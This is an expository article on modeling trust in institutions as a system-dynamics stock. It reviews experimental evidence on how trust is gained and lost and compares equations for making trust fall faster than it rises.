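# Modeling trust in institutions as a stock that builds slowly and falls fast

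## Whose trust, in what, and why it is modeled as a stock

Trust in institutions is people's willingness to depend on bodies such as courts, health agencies and police forces, whose conduct they mostly cannot check. It affects whether they use public services, take up new technology and comply with rules, so researchers who simulate societies need a way to represent it. Many treat it as a stock, a quantity that builds up and runs down over time. They often make it fall faster than it builds, in line with the psychologist Paul Slovic's finding that trust is easier to destroy than to create. They usually use system dynamics, a method for simulating stocks, the flows that change them and the feedback loops between them. The same method could help researchers study gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over society as AI replaces them in its institutions step by step.

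Before writing any equation, a modeler has to settle what the number called "trust" stands for. Much of what goes wrong later starts there.

### Trust and its relatives

In management research, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) usefully defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control them. The willingness is essential, since an employee whose boss always punishes people for bringing bad news can predict the boss's reaction without trusting the boss.

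System dynamics modelers have used nearly the same definition. *Knowledge Sharing and Trust in Collaborative Requirements Analysis* (Luna-Reyes, Black and colleagues, 2008) models a project in which New York agencies and homeless shelters designed a shared information system. The shelters were vulnerable because the agencies that would see their performance data could also use those data to cut their programs.

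Trustworthiness is how well the institution actually behaves, whatever people believe about it. (Mayer and colleagues mostly use the word for how the other party is perceived, which a modeler should count as belief.) The trust gap is trust minus trustworthiness. If citizens expect a benefits office to decide 80% of claims correctly and it decides 60% correctly, the gap is 0.2, so they trust it too much.

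Reliance is the actual use of an institution, or dependence on it, and it can rise while trust is low. Mayer and colleagues point out that people cooperate without trust when some outside power would punish cheating, or when they have no alternative. A driver who thinks the licensing office is hopeless still renews the license there. Anyone who infers trust from usage figures will therefore overestimate it for institutions that people cannot leave.

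Mayer and colleagues, following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, distinguish trust from confidence. People have confidence when they never consider the alternatives, as when they leave home each morning without a weapon. Trust begins once they see a risk and accept it. Martinez-Moyano and Samsa built a theory of government around trust and confidence. Distrust is the expectation that the other party will act badly, and the modeler has to choose whether to treat it as simply the low end of trust.

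The trust discussed so far is in a particular party, but people also differ in how readily they trust anyone at all, which Mayer and colleagues call the propensity to trust. The psychologist Julian Rotter measured it in the 1960s with statements about strangers in general and about whether parents usually keep their promises. Propensity matters most before a person knows anything about the other party, so in a model it fits in the starting value of the stock. *Do You Trust the Process?* (Balepur, Pei and Sundaram, 2025) models it this way, simulating a community to which an engineering charity offers goods such as solar panels. Each resident starts with a random level of trust that represents propensity, and what happens next depends on the charity. Because propensity differs from trust in a particular institution, a survey question about whether most people can be trusted is a poor substitute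 for one about the tax office.

### Stocks, flows and a bathtub

The standard picture of a stock is a bathtub, and Sterman (2009), in *Stocks and Flows*, a chapter of the textbook *Business Dynamics*, uses it to introduce the mathematics. The water in the tub is the stock, measured in liters. The tap and the drain are flows, measured in liters per minute. At every moment,

rate of change of the stock = inflow − outflow

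Suppose a tap adds 6 liters a minute to a tub and the drain removes a tenth of the water in it each minute. When the tub holds 20 liters, the drain removes 2 liters a minute and the level rises by 4. At 60 liters, the drain removes 6 liters a minute and the level stays constant, so 60 liters is the resting level. A tub that starts empty holds about 38 liters after ten minutes, 52 after twenty and 57 after thirty. The time constant is ten minutes, which is how long the stock takes to close about 63% of the distance to its resting level.

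The tub also contains a feedback loop, a circle of causes. More water makes the drain run faster, which lowers the level. This loop is balancing because it pushes the level back toward 60. A reinforcing loop enlarges a change instead. Mayer and colleagues describe one from research on supervision. A boss with little trust in an employee watches them closely, the employee resents it and cheats when the chance comes, and the boss, expecting the cheating, keeps watching.

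According to Sterman, in *Does formal system dynamics training improve people's understanding of accumulation?*, even highly educated adults often assume that a stock moves in step with its inflow. If a tub drains at 3 liters a minute, the water keeps rising when the tap is turned down from 6 liters a minute to 5, but many people will expect it to fall. Similarly, trust in an agency that had fewer scandals this year than last is still falling, only more slowly, if the losses exceed the gains, and it would be a mistake to conclude from the drop in scandals that trust must be recovering.

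### If every event stopped tonight

Sterman's textbook chapter offers a snapshot test for identifying stocks. If the scene were frozen, the stocks would be whatever one could still count or measure, including mental states. One could measure what people believe in the frozen scene, but not how fast they are changing their minds.

A stock keeps its value when all activity stops, and trust in the courts meets this test. If judges stopped hearing cases at midnight, newspapers stopped reporting on them and nobody talked about the courts at all, a citizen who trusted the courts the day before would still trust them in the morning. The number of judicial scandals per month and the volume of news coverage would both drop to zero, so they are flows, or things that drive flows. The test doesn't establish what happens to trust over the next decade, and a modeler may still want it to drift toward some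 resting level as memories fade.

Sterman illustrates a persistent belief with a traveler who has one bad flight and never uses the airline again. The low opinion survives even if the service has improved, partly because of inertia and partly because the traveler has stopped collecting evidence. The model of Mayer and colleagues implies something similar. In it, people revise their view of the other party after taking a risk and seeing how it turns out, so someone who takes no risk learns nothing at first hand. Low trust can therefore outlast the conduct that caused it, even if the public is not unusually stubborn.

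### A belief, not a fluid

The bathtub analogy misleads in one respect, because trust is not conserved the way water is. Citizens who stop trusting parliament do not thereby transfer an equal amount of trust to the courts, and a patient who recommends a doctor to a neighbor does not trust the doctor any less afterwards. A modeler should therefore not draw a flow from trust in one institution to trust in another. If the two move together, the model should include the evidence or mood that affects both.

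The flow itself also needs a different form. People revise a belief toward what the evidence suggests, and the further the belief is from the evidence, the more there is to revise. The simplest equation with this property is

change in trust per year = (level the evidence supports − current trust) / time constant

If a public's trust in an agency is 0.60, the agency's visible performance supports only 0.40, and the time constant is four years, then under the belief equation trust starts to fall at 0.05 a year. It is about 0.47 after four years and about 0.43 after eight, and it never goes below 0.40. If trust instead had a fixed leak of 0.05 a year, it would reach zero after twelve years and then turn negative, which is meaningless on a scale from 0 to 1. Modelers who use fixed leaks tend to add a floor to prevent this. The belief equation doesn't need one as long as the evidence stays on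 the scale.

Balepur and colleagues apply the same idea in discrete steps. After each round of services, a resident's new trust is a weighted average of old trust and new evidence, where the evidence combines the quality of service the resident has received with how evenly the charity has treated the resident's neighbors. If the new evidence has a weight of 0.1, each round closes a tenth of the gap between old trust and that evidence. Because the weight is the same in good rounds and bad ones, trust in their simulation rises as readily as it falls, and a modeler who wants slow gain and fast loss has to add that separately.

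### The first choices

Mayer and colleagues note that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete unless it specifies what they are being trusted to do. They treat ability as specific to a task, so good work at one job is little evidence of ability at an unrelated one. The public may trust a health ministry to approve vaccines but not to run a hospital. "The government" is particularly ambiguous, since one respondent may have the president in mind and another the post office. A modeler should name the institution narrowly enough that one set of events plausibly drives trust in it.

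A model must also define what 0 and 1 mean on its trust scale. Balepur and colleagues define trust as the probability that a resident accepts a service, so someone at 0.7 accepts about seven offers in ten. Trust could equally be the share of adults who tell a pollster that they trust the institution, or the share of cases in which people expect it to act well. The last definition has the advantage that trustworthiness fits on the same scale, which the trust gap requires. But 0.6 means something different under each definition, and a model that takes its starting value from one and its behavior from another will produce numbers that nobody can interpret.

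Acting on trust requires a separate decision. Mayer and colleagues propose that a person takes a risk if and only if their trust exceeds the perceived risk. *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) likewise treats the degree of trust as continuous and the decision to rely on someone as yes or no.

When people act on thresholds, it matters a great deal whose trust a model tracks. Suppose half the people in a country trust the election authority at 0.9 and the other half at 0.1, so the average is 0.5. Suppose also that people accept a disputed result when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive. If the perceived risk is 0.4, half of them accept the result, but a model with a single average citizen predicts that everyone does. If the perceived risk is 0.6, the same model predicts that nobody does, though half still do. An average can also hide changes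 over time. If a change of government leads the two halves to swap levels of trust, everyone's trust has changed but the average is still 0.5.

Averaging trust across the public distorts results less when behavior is proportional to trust. If trust is the probability of accepting an offer, two camps whose trust averages 0.5 accept half of all offers, just as a uniform public at 0.5 would. This match holds for only one time step, because the camps may then react to different events, or in opposite ways to the same event. A simple remedy is to model a separate stock for each camp, weighted by the camp's size.

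One number per group may not be enough to represent trust. Mayer and colleagues divide perceived trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity, and argue that a perceived lack of any one of them can undermine trust. An agency rated 0.9 for ability, 0.7 for benevolence and 0.2 for integrity would have a trust level of 0.6 if the model averages the ratings, but 0.2 if it uses the lowest. It is unclear which rule is right, and Mayer and colleagues leave open how low one quality can go before trust fails.

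Castelfranchi and Falcone object to representing trust as a single number at all. In their account, trust is a structure of beliefs about another party's abilities, motives and character, and a probability alone hides the parts that explain what people do. A father who wonders whether a boy can safely see his daughter home asks what the boy is like rather than what the odds are. People also take different precautions when they doubt someone's competence than when they doubt that person's willingness. Castelfranchi and Falcone even concede the economist Oliver Williamson's point that the word "trust" would be redundant if trust were only a subjective probability.

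System dynamics modelers reply that a model can be narrower than a theory of the mind. It needs only the part of trust that drives behavior, and a rough number for that part is better than none. Sterman (2002), in *All Models Are Wrong*, quotes Jay Forrester, the founder of the field, as saying that modelers who omit "soft" variables for lack of data in effect set their influence to zero, "probably the only value that is known to be wrong!" Sterman also requires modelers to define such variables rigorously, try to measure them, and test how much their results depend on the guess.

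That argument supports including trust more strongly than it supports representing trust as one number. Two agencies might both have a trust level of 0.4, one because people think it incompetent and the other because they think it corrupt. Better training may raise trust in the first but not the second, and a modeler with a single stock cannot represent the difference. A sensible rule is to begin with one number and split it when its components respond to different events or lead to different behavior, particularly if the model is meant to compare remedies.

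A modeler must also decide whether distrust needs its own stock. Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006), in *Models of Interpersonal Trust*, describe two schools. One, in which they place Mayer and colleagues, treats trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single line. The other treats them as two dimensions that can vary independently, so that both can exist at once in the same relationship, as Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998) proposed in *Trust and distrust*. Some apparent cases of both at once disappear when the modeler specifies what the institution is trusted to do. A patient who trusts a hospital's surgeons and distrusts its billing department has two objects of trust, each with its own level. But a single line can also give the same value, such as 0.5, to an institution that people have never heard of and one about which they hold strong and conflicting views, though the public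 will probably react very differently to the next piece of news about each. A second stock requires estimates of its own starting value, time constants and links to behavior. It is worth adding when surveys measure distrust separately, or when people do things, such as organizing against an agency, that low trust alone does not explain.

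## What experiments show about how trust is gained and lost

Modelers who make trust fall faster than it rises mostly rely, directly or indirectly, on a questionnaire about a nuclear power plant. Psychologists have since repeated it, found conditions under which the asymmetry disappears or reverses, and run experiments in which people lose money by trusting the wrong partner. Many of these studies do find the asymmetry, but it is smaller than commonly believed, and modelers can't use it directly as a rate in an equation.

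### Forty-five news items about a power plant

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) asked 103 college students to imagine a large nuclear plant in their community and gave them 45 hypothetical news items about its management. The students marked whether each item would raise or lower their trust in the managers, then rated how strongly, from 1 (very small impact) to 7 (very powerful impact).

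Bad news affected the students more than good news, even when Slovic matched the two by subject. When a report said that people living near the plant were in worse health than average, 50.0% of the students gave it a 6 or 7, compared with only 18.3% when the report said their health was better than average. The most effective good news was that a board of local citizens had legal authority to close the plant, but only 38.4% rated it at the top of the scale.

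Both examples are less clear-cut than they seem. Nobody expects a nuclear plant to improve its neighbors' health, so a report of good health is weak evidence about the managers, while a similarly worded report of poor health might indicate a leak. In the board example, people who can shut a plant down are less vulnerable to its managers, so they may have less need to trust them.

Slovic reported only the most extreme ratings. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, averaged all the answers in his data on a scale from −7 to +7. Bad items lowered trust by 4.73 on average and good items raised it by 3.07, an asymmetry ratio of about 1.5. The proverb that trust comes on foot and leaves on horseback implies a much larger difference. The effects also varied widely between items. For instance, careful training of employees raised trust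 considerably, while a failure to give to local charities hardly lowered it.

Slovic gave four reasons for the imbalance. Bad events are easier to notice, because an accident or a lie is a definite incident, while a day of safe operation at a plant is hardly an event. Bad events also carry more weight once people notice them, which is the reason the questionnaire tested. People find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news. Finally, distrust sustains itself, because people who distrust an institution avoid contact that might change their minds and interpret later events to fit their distrust.

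A modeler should represent these four reasons separately. An asymmetry ratio represents the extra weight of bad news, and arguably its greater credibility. Visibility determines how many events reach the public, and self-sustaining distrust is a reinforcing loop. A modeler who sets a high ratio to represent all four, then adds a loop in which distrustful people avoid the institution, counts self-sustaining distrust twice.

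Slovic also drew on work by Myron Rothbart and Bernadette Park, who asked people how many instances of behavior it would take to establish or refute that someone has a given trait. People judged favorable traits such as honesty "hard to acquire but easy to lose", and unfavorable traits easy to acquire but hard to lose. These ratings fit Slovic's result well, but they measure what people think would count as evidence about a person and, like his questionnaire, don't measure anyone's trust as it changes.

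### Whose bad news?

Psychologists call people's tendency to give more weight to bad news than to good news a negativity bias, and their tendency to give more weight to news that confirms what they already believe a confirmatory bias. Many people already dislike nuclear power, for example. Among people who dislike an industry, both biases predict that bad news about it will carry more weight than good news.

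In *New Information and Social Trust*, Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002) used two surveys covering the nuclear and food industries to look for signs that existing trust persists. People who distrusted an industry reported less trust than people who trusted it, after both good and bad news. Those who distrusted the nuclear industry also found bad news more informative than good news.

*Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) came closer to separating the two biases, using a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Negative events had more impact than positive ones in the sample as a whole, but respondents with clear opinions for or against the technology interpreted events to suit those opinions. Bad news also affected respondents with intermediate attitudes more than good news did, even though they had no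 strong opinion to confirm. So prior beliefs explain most of the pattern in this survey, and a negativity bias probably explains the rest.

Eiser and White then reversed the asymmetry. They described six good and six bad events and told participants that these had happened either in the nuclear industry or in the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. Bad news had the larger effect on trust in the nuclear industry, but good news had the larger effect for pharmaceuticals. Results for food additives were similar. Bad news about colorings outweighed good news only among people who already disliked them, and good news about vitamins tended to outweigh bad.

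Prior attitudes can survive a very large shock. Eiser and two colleagues happened to survey people about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident, and they questioned the same people again afterwards. Opposition had grown, but the shift was modest, and each person's earlier attitude still predicted the later one well. (They measured attitudes to nuclear power rather than trust in those who run it.)

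If prior beliefs matter this much, the average ratio of loss to gain may not describe anyone. Suppose an agency's supporters lose 0.03 of trust after a scandal and gain 0.04 after a success, while its critics lose 0.06 and gain 0.02. If the two groups are equal in size, the average loss is 0.045 and the average gain is 0.03, so the ratio is 1.5, as in Slovic's data. But the ratio is 0.75 for supporters and 3 for critics. After one scandal and one success, supporters trust the agency slightly more than before and critics trust it clearly less, but a model with a single average citizen would show only a small decline.

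### Events, policies and cover-ups

The gap between losses and gains in trust also depends on the kind of news. Eiser and White sorted Slovic's items into single events, such as an accident at a plant in another state, and standing policies, such as careful selection of employees. For events, the average loss was 5.10 and the average gain 2.50, a ratio of 2.0. For policies, the figures were 4.35 and 3.64, a ratio of 1.2. In a follow-up with about three dozen people, the ratio was 1.9 for events and 1.0 for policies. Their explanation is that a policy covers many occasions and is therefore better evidence of how an institution behaves than a single good deed. A modeler who gives an inspection reform and a lucky escape the same weight in the same inflow ignores this difference.

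Classifying events as "good" or "bad" also takes care. Eiser and White used a scheme from signal detection theory, the study of yes-or-no judgments made under uncertainty. Managers who look for danger can detect a real one (a hit), overlook it (a miss), mistakenly detect one that isn't there (a false alarm) or correctly find none (an all clear). In an experiment with about 64 people, each outcome had an open version, in which the managers told the public, and a closed version, in which they did not.

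False alarms that managers were open about raised trust, and did so more than hits they were open about. The heavy damage came from a miss that managers concealed. When they publicly admitted to having ignored corrosion that led to a toxic release, trust fell much less. Eiser and White do not expect people to forgive a long run of false alarms, and they suspect that a police officer who mistakenly shoots an innocent suspect would get no credit for caution. Still, a model of trust in a safety regulator would be wrong if it counted every error as a loss of trust.

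### Trust measured rather than imagined

Most of these participants estimated how a piece of news would affect them. Liang (2026), in *Is Bad Always Stronger Than Good?*, instead compared trust between groups. In this preregistered experiment with 1,973 people in mainland China, one group read about a street vendor who changed his frying oil every day, another read about a restaurant manager who kept using old oil, and a third read no story. They then answered a question about whether most people in society can be trusted. Compared with the group that read no story, the good story raised trust by 0.23 standard deviations and the bad one lowered it by 0.43, or 1.9 times as much.

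That is the best single estimate available, because the sample is large and participants didn't have to predict their own reactions. It is still imprecise, since a rough calculation from Liang's standard errors suggests the ratio could be anywhere from just above 1 to about 3.4. Another limitation is that the experiment measured trust in people generally, not in a particular institution.

Annabelle Roberts, Emma Levine and Jane Risen found a similar imbalance in 21 studies with nearly 12,000 people. Ten of the studies were online games in which pairs of players exchanged cash and later dealt with new partners, and the rest used everyday scenarios such as lending something to a neighbor. According to *For Consumers, Distrust Outweighs Trust*, from the McCombs School of Business, a bad experience raised distrust of the next person about twice as much as a good one raised trust. The effect was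 especially strong in people who had trusted someone and been exploited.

These studies examine how trust in one party affects trust in another, which matters for institutions because people rarely meet the same official twice. Similarly, when a doctor in one of Eiser and White's experiments wrongly judged a situation to be safe, participants trusted that doctor much less and doctors in general somewhat less.

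It may also matter whether people live through an event or only hear about it. Zhu, Yao and Jiang (2023), in *Vulnerability or resilience?*, had 286 Chinese students play two rounds of a game in which they could take a sure ¥10 or let a partner divide a larger sum, knowing the partner might split it evenly or keep most of it. The students rated their willingness to take the risk from 1 to 9. Among those who experienced the partner's choice, an unfair split lowered willingness by 1.32 points and a fair one raised it by 0.40. When a random draw decided the split, good and bad results made no significant difference. Among students who were given descriptions instead, good and bad information had symmetrical effects.

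The ratio among students who experienced the partner's choice is 3.3, the highest in this literature, but it rests on about 70 people, and the gain is so small that its margin of error includes zero. The difference between experiencing an event and hearing about it is more interesting than the ratio. Supporters of an industry can doubt a bad report about it or treat it as an exception, while a person whom a partner has just cheated cannot, which would explain why the supporters react less. But Liang's participants only read a story and still reacted more to the bad one, so this explanation is incomplete.

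### Recovery after exploitation and after lies

Slovic also claimed that lost trust returns slowly, if at all. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, tested this with 262 people, most aged 19 to 22, who played seven rounds of a game with what they believed was one partner. In each round the player could keep $6 or pass it to the partner. Money passed on tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. The experimenters scripted the partner to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every round after that. At the end they paid each player the earnings from one round drawn at random.

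Half of the players were also lied to. Before each of the first two rounds, their partner wrote that he or she would return $12, and then kept everything. Before round 3, some players received a promise to return $9 in every future round, some received an apology, some received both, and some received neither.

Players whose partner had exploited them without lying trusted again within a few rounds. When the partner made no promise or apology, the curve that Schweitzer and colleagues fitted to these players' choices levels off at about 89% passing the money (a figure implied by the projected earnings). For players the partner had lied to, it levels off at about 52%. Both levels are projections from a short game, but by round 6 the gap between the groups was already 36 percentage points.

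The groups did not differ in round 3, immediately after the partner's bad behavior. As the partner kept returning fair shares, the players who had been lied to responded less, and the gap between the groups reached 15 points in round 4 and 30 points in round 5. The lies seem to have held back the recovery rather than deepened the fall, although so few people may have been passing in round 3 that a deeper fall could not have shown up in the data.

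A promise raised passing in round 3 by 58 points if the partner had not lied before, but by only 7 points if the partner had. By round 6, players who had received no promise had nearly caught up with those who had received one from a partner who had not lied. The apology, which expressed regret but offered no compensation, made no detectable difference.

The important parameter for a modeler here is the resting level, the level toward which trust recovers. Schweitzer and colleagues fitted a curve much like the belief equation, though to a transformed probability, and found that deception lowered this level. A larger one-time loss would not reproduce that result, because trust would eventually return to the same level.

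Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment favored recovery in one respect, because players learned what the partner would have returned even in rounds when they kept their money. Outside the laboratory, people who walk away don't get this information. The result therefore applies best to institutions that people cannot avoid, such as a tax office, and least to a clinic that they can stop visiting. The relationships were also new and anonymous. "Recovery" here means only that players passed the money. On a final questionnaire about the partner's honesty, integrity and reliability, players who had heard no lies, promises or apologies gave an average of only about 3.5 out of 7.

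The timing of a breach may also matter. In *When Trust Backfires*, Vogt, Watabe and Komiya compared people in the United States and Japan and found that those who began with low trust tolerated early breaches better than those who began with high trust, but tolerated late breaches worse. A model may need to assign different losses of trust to a first scandal at a new agency and a first scandal at an old one, even if the conduct is identical.

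### Incompetence and dishonesty

Trust also depends on what kind of failure people think they have seen. In *Removing the shadow of suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004), students played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. In a videotaped interview, the recruiter mentioned that the candidate had reportedly filed an incorrect tax return in her last job. In one version she hadn't known the tax rules, and in the other she had understated a client's income on purpose.

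A pilot with 71 students measured the damage from each accusation before she could respond. Each accusation lowered ratings of the quality it concerned by about 3 points on a 7-point scale. Competence fell from 5.64 to 2.68 in one group, and integrity fell from 5.11 to 2.14 in the other. But willingness to hire her fell by 2.0 points after the charge of incompetence and by 2.8 after the charge of dishonesty. An average of the two qualities would not show this difference, since their total fell by almost the same amount in both groups.

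In the main experiments, with 200 and 444 people, the candidate either apologized or denied the charge. Apology generally worked better for incompetence and denial for dishonesty. In the first experiment, people rated her integrity at 5.32 if she apologized for not knowing the rules, but at 2.73 if she apologized for cheating and 4.39 if she denied it. The second experiment added an official ruling. If it found her guilty, those who had heard her deny the charge were much less willing to hire her than those who had heard her apologize, whichever charge it was. (On willingness to hire, the scores were about 2.8 after a denial and 4.1 or 4.2 after an apology.)

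When she denied the charge and the ruling cleared her, willingness to hire was 5.31 in the incompetence version and 5.67 in the dishonesty version. The pilot group had given 5.28 and 4.84 before hearing any accusation. The comparison is between different groups of students, but it suggests that trust lost to a false allegation can return at once when the allegation is refuted. A slow rate of gain would be wrong for that case, because people only have to discard the old evidence, not accumulate new evidence of good conduct.

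Kim and colleagues explain the difference between competence and integrity failures by how much people think a single act can prove. An incompetent accountant can't produce an excellent tax return, so one excellent return is strong evidence of skill, while one poor return is weaker evidence of incompetence because skilled accountants have bad days. One honest act proves little, because dishonest people also behave honestly when it suits them or someone is watching, but people assume that only a dishonest person cheats. On this account, a bad event outweighs a good one when people judge integrity, and the reverse is true when they judge competence. However, the experiments tested apologies and denials, and did not measure how much more one kind of event counts than the other.

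Something similar may happen with advice. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger gave one group accurate advice and another inaccurate advice, then gave both groups advice of average quality. The first group reduced its use of the advice more than the second increased it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* offers an explanation based on the groups' expectations. One answer that is far off gives people who expect accuracy a reason to reconsider, but people who expect erratic advice aren't surprised by an occasional good answer.

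Timothy Earle, Michael Siegrist and their colleagues attribute the asymmetry to mixing two kinds of trust. They distinguish social trust, which rests on a sense that an institution shares one's values and intentions, from confidence, which rests on its record (a different sense of the word from Luhmann's). *The Mechanism of Trust in Risk perception* (2013), a review of the debate, supports this account. It concludes that social trust is resilient and roughly symmetrical, that confidence is fragile, and that Slovic's questionnaire mostly measured confidence. It also finds that later studies only partly supported the asymmetry.

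This seems to clash with Kim and colleagues' view that failures of integrity, which are failures of values, do the lasting harm. Both can be right if shared values protect trust in an institution from evidence of poor performance but not from evidence that it never held those values. A health agency that people believe is on their side might keep their trust after a botched vaccine rollout but lose it if they learned that it hid side effects. None of these studies tested that combination directly. Still, the results on concealed misses in Eiser and White and on lies in Schweitzer and colleagues both suggest that dishonesty is what makes trust hard to regain.

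### From an impact rating to a rate of loss

A model needs the change in trust per month or year, which Slovic's study did not measure. His students predicted their own reactions, which people may do badly. They used a scale on which a 6 need not mean twice the impact of a 3, and a 6 for good news need not mean the same amount of trust as a 6 for bad news. A rating of 7 for a cover-up also does not show whether trust would still be low a week or ten years later. Liang's experiment avoids relying on predicted reactions and avoids much of the problem with the scale, but it measured trust only once, right after the story, so it does not show how long the change lasted either.

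The frequency of events is also missing, and it can easily matter more than the asymmetry. Suppose trust in an agency falls by 0.02 with each failure the public hears about and rises by 0.01 with each success it hears about, so that the ratio is always 2. If the public hears about 12 successes and 4 failures in a year, trust rises by 0.04. With 12 successes and 8 failures, it falls by 0.04. If the press reports all 4 failures in the first case but only half of the successes, trust falls by 0.02.

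The order of events may complicate this arithmetic. Burns, Pothos and White (2025) found in *Dwelling on the Bad* that, across several kinds of judgment task, a negative item affects people's response to a following positive item more than a positive item affects their response to a following negative one. If that holds for institutions, a success just after a scandal raises trust less than the same success in a quiet year.

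Survey data on trust in the people who manage the risks of biotechnology in Britain depart far from the ratio. *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers* (James and Marks, 2006) uses surveys from three years. The share of respondents with confidence in industry, universities and government on this subject fell from 40.2% in 1996 to 34.4% in 1999, during a run of alarming stories that followed the mad cow disease crisis. It then rose to 50.3% by 2002, nearly three times as fast as it had fallen.

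James and Marks find the rebound surprising under the asymmetry hypothesis, and suggest that prior attitudes and knowledge of science moderated the effect. But the rebound doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments. Hostile coverage peaked in 1999 and coverage then became more positive, so the public was probably getting a larger share of good news. Even with a ratio of 2, trust can recover quickly when good news is plentiful. Three surveys could also miss a sudden fall and partial recovery between them.

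The ratios that can be calculated or read from these studies are as follows.

| Source | Comparison | Loss divided by gain |
|---|---|---|
| Eiser and White | Slovic's 45 nuclear items | 1.5 |
| Eiser and White | Single events at nuclear plants, two studies | 2.0 and 1.9 |
| Eiser and White | Policies at nuclear plants, two studies | 1.2 and 1.0 |
| Eiser and White | Pharmaceutical industry | below 1 |
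| Liang | News stories and trust in people generally | 1.9 |
| McCombs School of Business | Experiences with one person and trust in the next | about 2 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Experience of a partner's choice | 3.3 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Described information | about 1 |

The studies used different scales and different kinds of trust, so averaging their ratios would be meaningless. But most of the ratios lie between 1 and 2, which is a sensible range for one bad and one good event of comparable size, with 2 as a starting value for single incidents and 1 for policies. A modeler should also run the model at 3, to cover the noisy upper end, and slightly below 1 for an institution that the public likes. None of these experiments supports a ratio of 5 or 10. If a model reproduces a collapse of trust only with a ratio that high, the modeler has probably left out something else, such as a burst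 of bad news, a feedback loop in which distrustful people stay away from the institution, or a discovered lie that lowered the resting level of trust.

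## Choosing an equation for slow gain and fast loss

An asymmetry ratio compares the effect of one bad event with that of one good event, and a modeler using it has to decide where to put the difference in the equation. Trust could fall at a faster rate than it rises, bad events could carry more weight, losses could come as sudden drops, or the public could remember past damage. These four versions look much alike on a graph of a single scandal, but trust settles at a different level and takes a different amount of time to recover in each.

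### Two speeds of adjustment

The smallest change to the belief equation is to give it a longer time constant when trust is rising than when it is falling:

dT/dt = (P − T) / τ, with τ = 12 months if P is above T and τ = 3 months if P is below T

T is trust, P is the institution's performance as the public perceives it, and dT/dt is the rate at which trust changes. Hines (2004) includes the version with a single time constant in *Molecules of Structure*, a collection of standard parts for system dynamics models. Hines's rules of thumb are that such a process is half complete after about 70% of a time constant and nearly complete after three. With the time constants above, trust makes half of its adjustment to a decline in performance in about two months and nearly all of it in nine. Half of the adjustment to an improvement takes more than eight months, and nearly all of it takes three years.

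Suppose trust and performance both start at 0.8, and performance drops to 0.4 for three months and then returns to 0.8. Trust falls to 0.55 and takes about 19 months to climb back to 0.75, which is the pattern most modelers mean by slow gain and fast loss.

The trouble starts when performance fluctuates. Suppose it switches every few days between 0.8 and 0.4 and spends equal time at each. Trust moves too slowly to follow and settles where the upward and downward pulls balance:

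(0.8 − T) / 12 = (T − 0.4) / 3, so T = 0.48

Mean performance is 0.6, so the public has a trust gap of −0.12 even though it sees everything the agency does. Trust would be 0.6 if performance stayed at 0.6 every day, and 0.57 if performance switched between 0.65 and 0.55, so the gap comes entirely from the variation. Slower swings reduce the gap somewhat. If each spell lasts a year, trust moves between about 0.40 and 0.65 and averages 0.51.

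Statisticians call the value 0.48 an expectile. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines an expectile as the number that minimizes a squared error with different weights for values above and below it. With equal weights, it is the mean. In the example, values above current trust have a weight of 0.2 and values below it 0.8, because trust falls four times as readily as it rises. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (2025) proves that a learner who reacts more strongly to bad surprises than to good ones converges to an expectile, for any bounded series of independent rewards. So a two-speed model has this bias whatever numbers the modeler chooses.

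The bias may be realistic, since the same work cites evidence that the brain learns from rewards in this lopsided way, and people may well trust an erratic agency less than a steady one. But the equation lowers trust whether the variation comes from erratic conduct or from noisy data. For example, two benefits offices might each decide 60% of claims correctly, one handling 20 claims a month and the other 2,000. If the modeler feeds in each month's observed accuracy, trust settles at about 0.59 in the large office and 0.54 in the small one, only because the small office's monthly figures vary more. A modeler should smooth the performance data first, so that the equation responds only to changes the public could plausibly notice.

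### Counting good and bad events

The event equation treats news as separate items and gives each kind its own strength:

dT/dt = g p (1 − T) − l n T

Here *p* and *n* are the numbers of good and bad events that reach the public each year, and *g* and *l* are the strengths of gain and loss. A good event closes a fraction *g* of the distance between trust and 1, and a bad event removes a fraction *l* of existing trust. Trust therefore stays between 0 and 1. Its outflow depends on its level, which Hines says is necessary to keep a stock from going negative.

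In *Coopetition-Gym v1*, Pant and Yu (2026) use this equation in discrete steps. Their software trains AI agents in simulations of business partners who both cooperate and compete. They set the gain to 0.10 and the loss to 0.30, a ratio they say "encodes" negativity bias. Trust rises from 0.2 to nearly 1 in about 60 steps of unbroken cooperation, and falls from 1 to nearly 0 in about 15 steps of unbroken defection.

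Trust comes to rest where gains equal losses:

resting level = gp / (gp + ln)

If *l* is three times *g* and good and bad events are equally common, the resting level is 0.25. For trust to rest at 0.8, good events would have to outnumber bad ones by 12 to 1.

Many modelers would expect a high *l* to make recovery slow as well. Rearranging the equation shows that it doesn't:

dT/dt = (gp + ln) × (resting level − T)

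This is the belief equation again, with a time constant of 1/(gp + ln) whether trust is above or below its resting level. Suppose *g* is 0.02, *l* is 0.06, and the public hears of five good and five bad events a year. Trust then rests at 0.25, and the time constant is 2.5 years. Whether trust starts at 0.45 or 0.05, it closes half the distance to its resting level in about 21 months. If *l* were only 0.02, trust would rest at 0.50 and the time constant would be five years. Tripling *l* here thus halves the time trust takes to settle. Changing the ratio *l*/*g* moves the resting level, and a modeler who raises *l* to slow recovery will instead get a faster return to a lower level.

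Pant and Yu's 60 steps and 15 steps don't contradict this, because trust moves at speed *gp* when every event is good and at speed *ln*, three times as fast, when every event is bad. Even after a single full-strength defection, which takes trust from 0.94 to 0.66 in their equation, restoring it takes 17 steps of perfect cooperation. This slow recovery requires the bad events to stop, which few large institutions manage.

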